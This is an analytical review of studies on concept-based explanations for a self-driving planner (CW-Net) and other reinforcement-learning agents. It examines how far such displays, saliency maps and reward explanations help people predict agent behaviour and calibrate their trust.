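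"It will do what I would do" is already a good guess about an agent trained to copy people, so an explanation can add most where the agent drives differently from people. Tomov (2026) writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the team used an earlier, experimental version of Motional's planner with "notable gaps". In simulations on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, the planner was competitive with the top entries overall but did slightly worse when starting from a stop.

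### Forcing the choice through concepts

CW-Net removes the final layer R and puts two new layers in its place:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ), then r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

The concept classifier C turns each path's list of numbers into a shorter list, cᵢ, with one entry per concept. The new reward layer R′ takes only those entries as input. Kenny and colleagues trained both layers together and left the rest of the network unchanged. The classifier learned to match labels for the type of scene, and the reward layer learned to choose the same path as the original planner.

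Here is an invented example with two concepts and two candidate paths. Suppose the reward layer multiplies "approaching stopped vehicle" by −4 and "close to another vehicle" by −1, and adds the results:

| Candidate path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.60 | 0.30 | −2.7 |
| Brake | 0.50 | 0.30 | −2.3 |

The car brakes because −2.3 is the higher reward. The dashboard shows the driver the concept values for the chosen path as percentages, including 50% for "approaching stopped vehicle". But the choice depends on how the values differ between the two paths, and the driver sees them for only one. If the value had been 0.50 for both paths, their rewards would have been equal and the planner would have had no basis for choosing braking.

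The concepts also explain only the choice among candidate paths. If the path generator never proposes a sensible way around an obstacle, the display can at most show why the chosen path ranked above the other poor ones.

Adding the new layers barely affected driving in simulation, where the wrapped planner scored within 1% of the original on every measure. In most of the track tests, the wrapped planner drove the car, so the driver saw an explanation of the planner in use. It is unclear whether the same was true in the Car Racing study of prototypes.

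### Stopping beside parked cars

The track tests took place on a closed course or private lot, with an experienced safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher who directed the testing. A screen showed the concept percentages next to a map of detected objects and the car's planned path. Kenny and colleagues describe three situations in which the explanations "proved beneficial". They don't report how often the display made no difference or misled the driver, so these situations show that it can help but not how reliably.

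In the first, the car kept stopping shortly before a zone for picking up and dropping off passengers. The driver thought the zone was the reason. The display instead showed the concept "close to another vehicle" as the reason, and there were parked cars nearby. To test this, the driver manually moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on. The concept's probability fell, and the car set off.

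This is fairly good evidence against the driver's first belief, though moving a car also changes its position relative to everything else, including the zone. Kenny and colleagues also used data from all their tests to estimate the concept's probability when the car's speed reaches zero. That figure accurately predicted when the car would stop and start in this incident. A driver could use it to forecast stops and starts, although it came from a statistical analysis and not from anyone's forecasts.

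According to a footnote, this incident involved a different version of CW-Net, in which the classifier runs in parallel with the decision. The concepts therefore describe the planner's internal state but don't control what it does. So the argument that every decision passes through the concepts doesn't apply here, and the evidence that parked cars caused the stop comes from moving the car.

### Braking for a vehicle that wasn't there

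At another spot, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. Shortly before each stop, however, the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although the road ahead was clear. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

The two runs were almost identical. Kenny and colleagues aligned the curves from both runs in time and measured the distance between them. The distance was 1.12 for the concept's probability and 1.6 for the car's speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events.

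Removing the cone showed that the driver's explanation was wrong, but not that the display's was right. Any other cause, such as a quirk in the map at that location, would have produced the same result. The support for the display's explanation comes from the network's design, in which the reward layer receives only concept information, and from a pattern across the tests, in which the car tended to slow down when the displayed concept rose above 50%.

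Even so, the concept's value could be high partly because the chosen path involves braking. The classifier's input combines the scene with a candidate path, and a path that stops on an open road has something in common with the paths that cars take behind stopped vehicles. The value might therefore be high even if nothing in the scene resembles a stopped vehicle. Comparing the value across all the candidate paths would help to settle this. If it was high even for paths that continued at full speed, something about the scene was responsible.

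A label that rises whenever the car is about to brake may be enough for a driver who only wants to know what happens next, even if it doesn't reflect the cause of the braking. The cause matters more to someone trying to predict where else the car will brake for no reason. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that a scene resembles the "approaching stopped vehicle" scenes in its training data, but not why. After this test, the driver could predict another stop at the same spot, but would have to watch the display on any other stretch of empty road.

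### Stopping for a cyclist the planner ignored

In the last incident, nothing appeared to be wrong. The driver repeatedly approached a cyclist and switched on self-driving at a speed that felt safe. The car stopped every time, which the driver took to mean that the planner had noticed the cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout.

As the tests went on, the driver noticed the low reading and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The team learned only afterwards that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate, rule-based safety system had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

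The driver's caution was therefore justified, and it came before anyone knew the reason for it. That is better evidence than an explanation that only sounds right in hindsight. But it comes from one driver, there were no comparison runs without the display, and a researcher directed the tests from inside the car. A driver might also slow down over repeated runs at a cyclist for reasons unrelated to the display.

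The display showed that something was missing, but not why. When Kenny and colleagues describe the test, they attribute the problem to the planner's missing inputs, but in their conclusion they suggest that the training data may have had too few cyclists or that part of the training method didn't work. These problems need different fixes, because more training scenes with cyclists won't help if the planner receives no information about cyclists.

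This incident also shows why it's important to be clear about what people are predicting. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the explanations helped the safety driver better predict the vehicle's behaviour in surprising situations, citing the cyclist test as its example. But the car stopped for the cyclist every time, as the driver had originally forecast, so someone who trusted the display and forecast that the car would drive on would have been wrong. The display instead improved the driver's understanding of the planner, and with it the ability to foresee what would happen if the backup system failed.

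The cyclist test is a counterexample to Tomov's claim about CW-Net that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The concepts can explain the planner's choice, but a real car has other systems that can intervene, and the display doesn't cover them.

The driver may also have had another clue, because the screen showed the planned path as well as the detected objects, and the planner was choosing paths that led into the cyclist. If the screen showed those paths as they were before the safety system intervened, an attentive driver could have spotted the danger without any concepts. A planned path is already a forecast of the car's next action, so concepts have to add something to it, such as a warning about a situation the car hasn't reached yet or a reason to doubt that it will handle that situation properly.

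### Did people give up the driver's mistaken belief?

Kenny and colleagues recreated the three incidents online for 120 participants to see whether other people would respond like the driver. One group saw CW-Net's explanation, and the control group saw a generic one so that both groups had a similar amount to take in. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief, for instance that the car had stopped because of the cone.

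| | Average agreement with the mistaken belief | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Generic explanation | 5.46 | 0.89 |
| Concept explanation | 3.37 | 1.63 |

The difference is very large, at 1.58 standard deviations (p < 0.001). If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random person who saw the concepts would agree less with the driver's mistaken belief than a random person in the control group about 87% of the time. Ratings also varied much more in the concept group, which suggests that some people largely dropped the belief while others mostly kept it.

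Participants rated their agreement with the driver's theory, but nobody had to predict what the car would do. The test was also rather easy for the explanation to pass. Only one group had just seen a specific alternative to the driver's theory, and anyone who took the display at face value would give the theory a lower rating, whether the display was right or wrong. To find out whether people can tell a good explanation from a bad one, the researchers could have shown another group a false concept, such as "close to cyclist" next to the cone. If agreement had fallen just as far, the result would mainly show that people believe whatever they see on the display.

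Doubting the wrong cause is also easier than identifying the right one, because a participant could decide that the passenger zone probably wasn't the cause without realizing that the parked cars were.

The researchers already knew the results of the track tests, so they could have asked participants to predict them. For example, they could have asked whether the car would still stop after someone removed the cone, or whether it would set off again if the driver moved it away from the parked cars. Participants who understood the explanation should have got both questions right, while any who shared the driver's first belief should have got the cone question wrong.

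### The later studies of forecasting

The version published in *Nature* does include forecasts. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes two online studies that tested whether explanations helped people anticipate the car's behaviour:

| Participants | What is known of the design | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 experts from Motional and 30 non-experts | Tested whether explanations helped people anticipate the car's behaviour | Better predictions |
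| 99 people, after attention checks | Compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering | Better predictions, including during surprising events |

MIT News adds that the online studies used real driving situations from Las Vegas roads and that the improvement in people's predictions was significant. Neither account gives the wording of the questions, the number of correct answers or the size of the improvement. Neither compares the gain during surprising events with the gain during ordinary ones. Both accounts report that the concepts helped, but they don't give enough detail to calculate what share of people's errors the concepts removed, as we can for the strategy-game studies.

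The study of 99 people has a sensible control. Everyone got some information about the car, so the concept group's advantage can't come simply from having something extra to look at. The control group saw speed and steering, which are useful for forecasting because a car that is already slowing down will often keep slowing. This makes the concept group's advantage more impressive than it would be over a group that saw nothing.

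Group size is less of a worry here than in many studies in this field. If the 99 people were split evenly into two groups, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. But nine experts are too few to show whether concepts help experts more or less than other people, unless the difference is very large.

According to The Rundown, a person was driving the car manually when the team made the public-road recordings for the study of 99 people. The concepts came from the planner, which wasn't controlling the car. If the researchers marked a forecast as correct when it matched what the car did in the recording, participants were predicting a human driver's behavior rather than the planner's.

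Concepts could still help participants predict what the human driver did. The label "approaching stopped vehicle" describes the road ahead, and a human driver will usually brake for a stopped vehicle too. The planner had learned from human drivers, so the two should mostly agree in ordinary traffic. But the label would then help by describing the scene, as a passenger might by pointing out a hazard. Correct predictions wouldn't show that participants had learned anything about how the planner makes decisions, and understanding the planner could even lead them to wrong answers. If the planner would have braked for a phantom vehicle where the human driver carried on, a participant who understood the planner perfectly would predict braking and get the answer wrong.

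If the researchers instead marked forecasts against the path the planner would have chosen, the study did test people's knowledge of the agent. How to interpret the result for surprising events also depends on which path they used. A pedestrian who steps into the road surprises everyone, and a label that draws attention to the pedestrian is useful whoever is driving. Braking at an empty spot is surprising only because of how the planner works, and the track tests were about this sort of event.

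The findings also don't show that a driver could use the concepts in time. The Rundown reports that the researchers' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner, and notes that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A car going 50 kilometres per hour travels about 14 metres every second. A driver on a track can repeat the same approach until the pattern becomes clear, but on a public road they may have only one chance to notice that a percentage is too low.

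### A faithful unit can have an inaccurate label

Kenny argues in the MIT News article that CW-Net's explanations come with "certain guarantees" because the system is causally faithful, meaning that the displayed concepts are the ones that determine the planner's choice. This is true of the main version of the network in the sense that the reward layer receives only the concept values, so the planner can't choose a path for a reason that bypasses them.

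An explanation such as "the car stopped because it was approaching a stopped vehicle" implies both that a particular unit in the network influenced the decision and that this unit stands for approaching a stopped vehicle. The network's design supports the first claim. The second depends on how well the unit matches its label, and the figures for that match in the 2024 preprint are poor.

On scenes that the classifier had not seen in training, its average *precision* was 23%, meaning that when it reported a concept, the concept was actually present less than a quarter of the time. Its average *recall* was 77%, so it detected about three quarters of the cases in which a concept was present. Average accuracy was 54%. These are averages over many concepts, but a single invented concept that is present in 164 of 1,000 scenes would produce all three figures:

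| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports it | 126 | 423 |
| Classifier doesn't report it | 38 | 413 |

The classifier would report this concept 549 times and be wrong 423 times. Someone who always answered "absent" would be right in 836 scenes, compared with the classifier's 539. The display shows percentages instead of a plain yes or no, so a driver can ignore low values. The classifier may also do much better on some concepts than it does on average. Still, MIT News overstates the results when it says that training on 130 million labelled scenes lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The Rundown notes that the supplementary results of the *Nature* version still show classification errors.

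Kenny and colleagues respond that the phantom vehicle explanation was faithful even though there was no vehicle in front of the car, because the planner stopped after wrongly detecting one. On this view, a false label can be what a driver needs to see. A display that always described the road correctly would have shown no vehicle, and the driver would still have blamed the cone.

That is a good answer when the planner itself has made the mistake. But the label could also be wrong because the new classifier misreads the original network. The wrapped planner would then act on the misreading, so the display would still be faithful to the wrapped planner, but the fault would lie in the classifier that the researchers had added. Running the original planner past the same spot would help to distinguish these causes. If it brakes there too, the problem was probably there before CW-Net.

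A unit may also carry more information than its label suggests, a possibility the answer doesn't cover. Researchers who study concept-based networks call this *leakage*. CW-Net's training allows leakage because the units have to match the labels and also give the reward layer enough information to reproduce the original planner's choices.

The wrapped planner drives almost exactly as well as the original, so its reward layer can hardly be choosing paths from the concept labels alone. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, every candidate path is close to another vehicle, so a yes/no answer would be the same for all of them and would give the reward layer no basis for choosing one. The useful information must be in small differences between the concept values, perhaps 71% for one path and 68% for another. Those differences might reflect speed, position in the lane or anything else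 that helps to pick the right path, so the reward layer may be using the value that the reader sees labelled "close to another vehicle" partly as a measure of something else.

Two tests could show how much this matters. Researchers could replace the values with the correct yes/no labels for each scene and see whether the planner still drives well. If its driving got much worse, it had been relying on information that the labels don't contain. They could also take a recorded scene, such as the approach to the cone, set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for every path, and check whether the planner still chooses to brake. This would test whether the named concept caused the stop or the other units would have produced it anyway.

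The effect of an inaccurate label on people's predictions depends on whether they can see the display. A driver who has watched the car for a few hours may learn that it brakes whenever a certain bar jumps above 50%. This rule works even if the bar's label is wrong or missing. Without the display, the driver has to rely on what the label means. Someone who has learned that "the car brakes when it approaches a stopped vehicle" will see a clear road and expect the car to keep going.

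## Do concept explanations calibrate trust, or only raise it?

A good display of concepts should lead a driver to trust a self-driving car in some situations and doubt it in others. Tests with image and email classifiers give some evidence that concepts help people reject wrong answers, but the results differ between tasks. Most studies that report on trust in agents trained by reinforcement learning measured ratings or comprehension, so they can't show whether people rely on the agent at the right moments.

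### Three measurements called trust

Some studies measure trust with a *rating* of how much people say they trust a system. Others use the *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which a person's decision matches the system's. A few measure *discrimination*, which is whether people follow the system more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and only this measure shows whether trust is calibrated.

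Suppose a system is right in 70 of 100 cases, and two people each follow it 70 times:

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Agreement rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 100 |
| Second person | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 70% | 58 |

The last column assumes that there are only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one. The second person follows right and wrong answers at the same rate, as they would if they chose at random which answers to follow. They would have made 70 correct decisions instead of 58 by following the system every time. An agreement rate equal to the system's accuracy is therefore not evidence of calibrated trust, although it looks like it.

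People may also agree with a system because they had already reached the same answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore compares each person's first answer with their final one, and infers reliance only where the first answer differed from the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the reliance level in the same way:

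γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer, given that AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

They then compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. Following the AI too often or too rarely causes *reliance loss*, and following it on the wrong occasions causes *discrimination loss*. Suppose the second person initially disagreed with the AI in all 100 cases, and an ideal decision-maker could have spotted every wrong answer. The ideal decision-maker would then have followed the AI in 70% of cases, as this person did, so all 42 of this person's mistakes count as discrimination loss.

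### Dermatologists and a concept-based classifier

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested concept-bottleneck classifiers, which have the same structure as a concept-bottleneck agent but label a picture instead of choosing an action. In the first study, one network detected clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale" in a photograph of skin, and a second network used those concepts to predict whether the condition was malignant.

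Twelve dermatology experts each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The classifier was right on seven of the ten. Every expert could see the concepts and change their values with sliders, which updated the classifier's diagnosis.

| | Judgements | Agreement with the first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Expert changed no concept | 88 | 81.8% |
| Expert changed at least one concept | 32 | 65.6% |

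The first figure is almost 12 points above the classifier's accuracy, and the second is about 4 points below it. Furby and colleagues conclude that correcting concepts helps people calibrate their trust, and that people who didn't correct any concepts seemed to trust the classifier too much.

The data don't really support this conclusion. The study compares two sets of cases, not experts who could correct concepts with experts who couldn't. An expert who doubts a diagnosis has reason to look for a faulty concept, so disagreement may have led to the corrections instead of the other way round. The reported p-value of 0.03 is also one-sided. A two-sided test gives about 0.06, and even that treats 120 judgements by 12 people as independent.

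Furby and colleagues don't report how often experts followed right and wrong diagnoses, but this can be estimated roughly from the totals. The classifier was right in 84 of the 120 judgements. The experts agreed with its first diagnosis 93 times and were correct 94 times. Because there were only two possible answers, they must have followed about 76 of the 84 right diagnoses (90%) and about 17 of the 36 wrong ones (just under half). The calculation doesn't give whole numbers, so one of the counts may be slightly off.

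The experts therefore did discriminate, but they could have done so without the concepts, because dermatologists can often recognise a melanoma themselves. Comparing them with a group that saw only the diagnosis would have shown how much the concepts added.

### When agreement rises after a correction

The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, in eight groups of 13. They played Blackjack while a classifier suggested moves based on the cards. Half of the groups used a classifier that was 98.9% accurate in tests, and the other half used one that was 81.3% accurate.

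People who saw the concepts agreed with the classifier more often (one-sided p = 0.036) and chose the best move more often (one-sided p = 0.042) than people who saw only its suggestion. More agreement was good when the classifier was accurate, as people made the best move 91.0% of the time with concepts and 84.6% without them.

Correcting concepts had a less clear effect. Participants agreed with the classifier on 86.7% of the roughly 60 moves for which they changed a concept, compared with 77.1% of other moves. Participants who made corrections did not play significantly better, and Furby and colleagues warn that corrections can lead to overtrust.

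However, the 86.7% counts agreement with any answer the classifier gave, including its answers after the correction. Agreement with its original suggestion was 76.7%, almost the same as for the other moves. A player could adjust the sliders until the classifier recommended the move they already wanted, and this would count as agreement. Some players may have trusted the revised answer too much, but others may have steered the classifier to their own choice.

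### Separating right advice from wrong advice

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that scored people separately on the items the classifier got right and those it got wrong. In the first study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the second, 342 told apart two species of sparrow. Everyone judged ten items, and the classifier's advice, for those who had it, was right on eight and wrong on two.

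Because there were two possible answers, accuracy also shows how often people followed the advice. The figures marked "about" come from combining the published averages, and rounding could shift the figures for wrong sparrow answers by around five points.

| Task and what people saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, answer only | about 88% | 45% |
| Emails, answer and concepts | about 87% | 32% |
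| Sparrows, answer only | 85% | about 45% |
| Sparrows, answer and concepts | 90% | about 50% |
| Sparrows, answer and concepts they could change | 89% | 40% |

In the email task, concepts made people less likely to follow wrong advice (p = 0.047) and hardly affected how often they followed right advice. This pattern indicates better calibration. A study that measured only how often people agreed with the classifier would have found slightly less agreement among people shown concepts, and might have reported this as lower trust.

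This result didn't replicate in the sparrow task. People who saw concepts they couldn't change followed both right and wrong advice slightly more often than people who saw only the answer, but neither difference was significant. People with no advice got roughly 69% of the classifier's two difficult birds right, which was better than any group with advice, but again not significantly.

In both tasks, overall trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups that received advice. The ratings therefore did not reflect the improvement in the email task.

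Participants who could change concepts mostly changed those the classifier had got wrong. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. About a third of these participants never changed a concept. Excluding them raises accuracy on the classifier's wrong answers from 60% to 65%, but the people who used the controls may have been more careful to begin with.

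### From single answers to agents that keep acting

Unlike a classifier's answer to one image, an agent's action affects what it faces next. So does a person's decision to step in, since a driver who takes the wheel may put the car in a position it would never have reached by itself. An agent's mistakes are also harder to identify, because a poor move in Connect 4, for example, may do no harm until several moves later.

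Rare mistakes also matter more in a long sequence. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 39% chance of making at least one over 500 steps. An operator can't check a list of concepts at all 500 steps, so they have to know which kinds of situation need attention.

People's ability to notice a wrong concept probably carries over, as long as they can compare the concept with what they see. The safety driver who noticed the low "close to cyclist" reading and slowed down had a sound reason to rely on the car less. The earlier user study of prototype-wrapper networks also reportedly found better-calibrated trust.

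### A trust rating for a decision tree

*ReShap* describes a "trust calibration task" for people judging reinforcement learning agents. The method copies an agent's policy into a simpler model, such as a decision tree. It runs the agent for 1,000 games, uses a neural network to reduce each screen to 16 numbers, and fits the tree to the agent's choices. One path through the Ms. Pac-Man tree goes like this:

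1. Feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so go right.
2. Feature 7 is 0, which is below 1.97, so go left.
3. Feature 11 is 11.71, which is below 20.08, so take action 7.

These features have no names or known meaning, so the tree isn't a concept-based explanation. A reader can follow the tree without knowing whether feature 13 has anything to do with a ghost.

After working out the tree's action in four situations, the 50 participants rated their trust in the tree once, from 1 ("I would not rely on this model's decisions at all") to 5 (full reliance). The paper shows the answers and ratings only in charts and doesn't state averages. The questions list values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, which don't match the example path above, so it is unclear how participants were meant to use the tree.

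In the planned trust task, participants were to watch paired clips of the original agent and its simplified copy and rate their trust in each on a five-point scale, but the results section describes only the single rating after the four questions. *ReShap* concludes that the method preserves human trust, but it reports no rating of the original agent for comparison.

Even a full set of clip ratings wouldn't show calibration by itself. A single rating covers every situation, so it can't show whether a person would rely on the agent in a quiet corridor and step in when two ghosts approach. There is also no correct rating for an agent that succeeds, say, 80% of the time, because one person might reasonably give it a 3 and another a 4, depending on how much failure matters to them.

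Trust ratings are more informative when the agents differ in known ways. For one Ms. Pac-Man agent, a decision tree copy scored almost the same as the original, while a linear formula reached only 41.9% of the original's score. People with well-calibrated trust should rate the linear copy lower. But they should not trust a copy just because it acts much like the original. In Lunar Lander, a tree that agreed with one agent in 78% of situations earned 45.6% of the agent's score, while another simple model agreed in only 73% and earned 198.4%.

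### Comprehension reported as trust

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) define trust differently, as whether people can understand the explanations. Their agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker sometimes forces it to take harmful actions. They compared an unprotected agent with three versions that had some form of safety training or backup.

One explanation gave the reward the agent could expect from a given moment and the penalty it could expect for breaking safety rules. Another was a graph that grouped situations under English descriptions, built from terms a user supplied, and showed the agent's actions as arrows. This graph is close to a concept-based explanation. The full xSRL explanation added the two numbers to the graph and, where possible, marked each action as serving the task or safety.

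The 270 participants were split into nine groups of 30, one for each combination of explanation and protected agent. They answered four questions:

- What will the agent probably do in a high-risk state?
- Why did it choose that action?
- Will it reach the goal safely?
- Which of two agents is safer, and how confident are you?

The first and third questions ask for an action forecast and a failure forecast. But participants had already watched videos of the agent failing under attack and succeeding with protection, so they could have answered the third from memory. The published scores also combine the first three questions:

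| Explanation | Correct for unprotected agents | Correct for protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with numbers | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined explanation works best. But it did no better than the graph alone for unprotected agents, and its lead for protected agents was 10 correct answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. The advantage of either graph over the two numbers for unprotected agents is more convincing. The paper reports no significance tests, and the study had no group without an explanation.

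(A separate breakdown gives 40.2% for the graph with one protected agent. The overall average of 73.7% implies 67.8%, so the lower figure is probably an error.)

The fourth question shows that confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. Only 40% of the group given the two numbers picked the safer agent, which is worse than guessing, yet the reported share with high confidence was 53%. In the group given the graph, 90% picked correctly, but the share with high confidence was 45%.

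The graphs were not very faithful. They predicted the action correctly 43% of the time for the unprotected agent under attack and only 32% to 34% of the time for the protected agents, so an operator who understood a graph perfectly and relied on it to forecast actions would often be wrong. Participants scored higher on questions about the protected agents, even though those agents' graphs were less accurate. The study shows that people understood some explanations better than others, but participants did not rate their trust or decide when to rely on an agent.

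### Would better forecasts calibrate trust?

In principle, better forecasts of what an agent will do should help people calibrate their trust in it. If the agent's mistakes and the person's are equally bad, the person should let the agent act whenever it is more likely than they are to act correctly. An explanation that improves their estimate of the agent's chance of acting correctly in each situation should therefore help them step in at the right times. Gyevnar and Towers similarly argue that a good explanation shows why an agent acts, which helps people learn when to trust it and when to contest its decisions.

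But the argument depends on people predicting when the agent will fail, and predicting its actions isn't always enough for that. A beginner may correctly predict AlphaZero's next move without knowing whether it is a good one. Knowing the agent's average success rate isn't enough either, because p would then be the same in every situation. Guo and colleagues point out that telling people how accurate a system is may correct their general expectations, but they may still fail to recognise when it is wrong.

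People may also feel that they can predict a system when they can't. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) tested this with 200 people and a program that classified the sentiment of text. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how accurately people predicted its answers. Making the program more random reduced people's accuracy but didn't make the program feel less predictable. People who found the program more predictable did tend to predict it better, but trust was negatively associated with correct predictions.

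In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), text explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding, which partly explained a rise in their trust. The study did not test whether they actually understood more. If explanations make people feel that they understand an agent without helping them predict what it will do, their trust may rise without good reason.

*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) found something similar with systems that answer questions about pictures. Participants saw wrong answers from systems that had trouble recognising colour. Those who also saw explanations rated all of the systems' abilities higher, including colour recognition, although the researchers had expected explanations to expose the problem. The Connect 4 and Lunar Lander players who thought they had improved, whether or not their scores had, are another reason not to take such ratings at face value.

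The evidence from Singh and colleagues' coffee-making agents is less clear. Explanations raised trust ratings (p = 0.034) even though the agents always failed. But one questionnaire item was "I am wary of the tool", and some participants may have thought "the tool" meant the error reports. Trusting those reports more would have been reasonable, since they did help.

Experience with feedback can calibrate trust even without an explanation of how a system works. In one condition of *Learning to Trust* (2026), an AI's confidence signals were reversed. Participants learned to partly correct for this. Their hit rate rose from 51% in early trials to 73% in late ones, while their false-alarm rate fell from 68% to 35%. People who watch an agent for long enough might similarly learn that a concept display is unreliable in certain situations, if the failures happen often enough to learn from and aren't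 too severe.

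## How do saliency maps and reward decompositions compare?

Saliency maps can help people notice that an agent relies on the wrong thing, but there is little evidence that they help people predict what it will do. Reward decompositions have helped people work out what an agent values, but in tests unusually well suited to this kind of explanation. Hardly any experiments have compared concept-based explanations directly with either method, so most comparisons rely on separate studies that used different games and questions.

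### Identifying Ms. Pac-Man's goal

The most recent comparison of several methods, by Towers and colleagues, tested whether people could identify an agent's goal rather than predict its next action. They tested goals because agents are trained to maximize reward over a whole game, so someone debugging an agent needs to know what it is working towards. Goals also have a definite right answer, because the researchers set each agent's reward themselves.

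One agent was trained to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible, one to survive, and one to lose a life as fast as possible. Each of the 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions with each kind, choosing the agent's goal from these four goals. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | What people saw | Correct | Share of the gap between guessing and a perfect score |
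|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clip | A video of what the agent did from a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 37% |
| Future rewards | A text and chart of the reward expected at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 13% |
| Next action | A sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 5% |
| Saliency map | A SARFA map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | −3% |

With 400 answers for each explanation, a score within about four percentage points of 25% is hard to distinguish from guessing, so neither the maps nor the action sentences clearly helped. SARFA is not a weak saliency method, since its maps did better than those of earlier methods in *Explain Your Move*'s human studies with chess positions.

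Unsurprisingly, the clips did best. Someone who watches the agent chase a blue ghost has seen it pursue the goal and doesn't need its reasons explained. Like a prototype, a clip presents a stored situation, but it also shows what the agent did next.

The "future rewards" explanation splits the reward by time instead of by kind, so it is not a reward decomposition in the sense used here. A split by kind, with bars labelled "dots" and "ghosts", would have nearly revealed the goal. The study also had no concept explanation, because the action sentences used ordinary words but gave no reason for the action. Nobody answered without an explanation, so it is unclear how much people could have worked out from the situation alone.

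Rushing may have lowered all the scores. Half of the participants finished the survey, including 16 goal questions, in about 14 minutes or less. Several also said that the task or the explanations confused them.

### Which goals people got wrong

When shown clips, people identified the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the dot-eating agent 40.5% of the time. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the other one slightly more often than they identified it correctly. The two strategies overlap, and a short clip may not show the difference.

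People shown the future rewards had 50.5% accuracy on the agent that tried to lose a life and about 30% on the other three. Only that agent expected negative rewards, so the minus sign was enough to identify it. This is a sensible use of the explanation, but it won't help people tell apart two agents that both expect positive rewards.

With the action sentences, people got 46.5% of the survival questions right, but this may overstate how much the sentences helped. People chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions with this explanation. If they had spread those answers evenly over the four agents, they would have got 36% of the survival questions right without learning anything from the sentences.

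With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals, which Towers and colleagues take as a sign that people consistently misread the maps. That may be right, but if people had guessed at random, there would still have been about a 32% chance that the right answer didn't come top for any goal. The better evidence of misreading is that people mistook the agent that was trying to die for one that was trying to eat dots in 37 of about 100 answers, while no other answer was chosen more than 25 times.

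### Confident wrong answers

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. Combining the two highest and the two lowest ratings gives the following figures:

| Explanation | Share of answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Correct when unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clip | 68% | 57% | 38% |
| Future rewards | 45% | 37% | 35% |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 33% |
| Saliency map | 47% | 24% | 18% |

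People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only with the clips. With action sentences, they felt confident about more than half of their answers, but nearly three quarters of those answers were wrong. They rated their understanding of the action sentences about as high as that of the clips (3.50 against 3.56 out of 5), but scored 24 points lower with the sentences. They gave the future rewards the lowest ratings for understanding, but had their second-highest accuracy with them. Asking users which of these explanations they understand is therefore probably a poor way for a developer to choose between them.

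### Saliency maps and Pac-Man's next move

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts 32 works that produce saliency maps, but few studies have tested whether people can forecast an agent's actions with them. One of the earliest that did was by Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*. Their method finds the objects on the screen, paints over one at a time with the background colour, and measures the change in the value of the action the agent has chosen:

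w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

If removing a ghost raises the value from 10 to 14, w is −4 and the ghost counts as bad for the agent. If removing a dot lowers the value from 10 to 9, w is +1 and the dot counts as good. The map shades each object by w, so unlike most saliency maps, it shows whether an object is good or bad for the agent as well as how much it changes the value.

Forty people watched ten clips of the agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, each stopping just before an important turn. Half then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and half saw saliency maps of the same frames. Everyone predicted which way Pac-Man would go. The group with maps was right 58.0% of the time and the group with screenshots 56.5%. If the spreads that Iyer and colleagues report are standard deviations, the true difference probably lies between 6 points in favour of the screenshots and 9 points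 in favour of the maps, so a small benefit from the maps is possible but a large one is unlikely.

The comparison put the saliency maps at an avoidable disadvantage. They replaced the screenshots instead of adding to them, so people with maps couldn't see what each object was or where the walls ran. But people could see the maps while predicting the agent's action, and the maps were calculated using the value of the action it chose. The maps may therefore have contained a clue to the answer.

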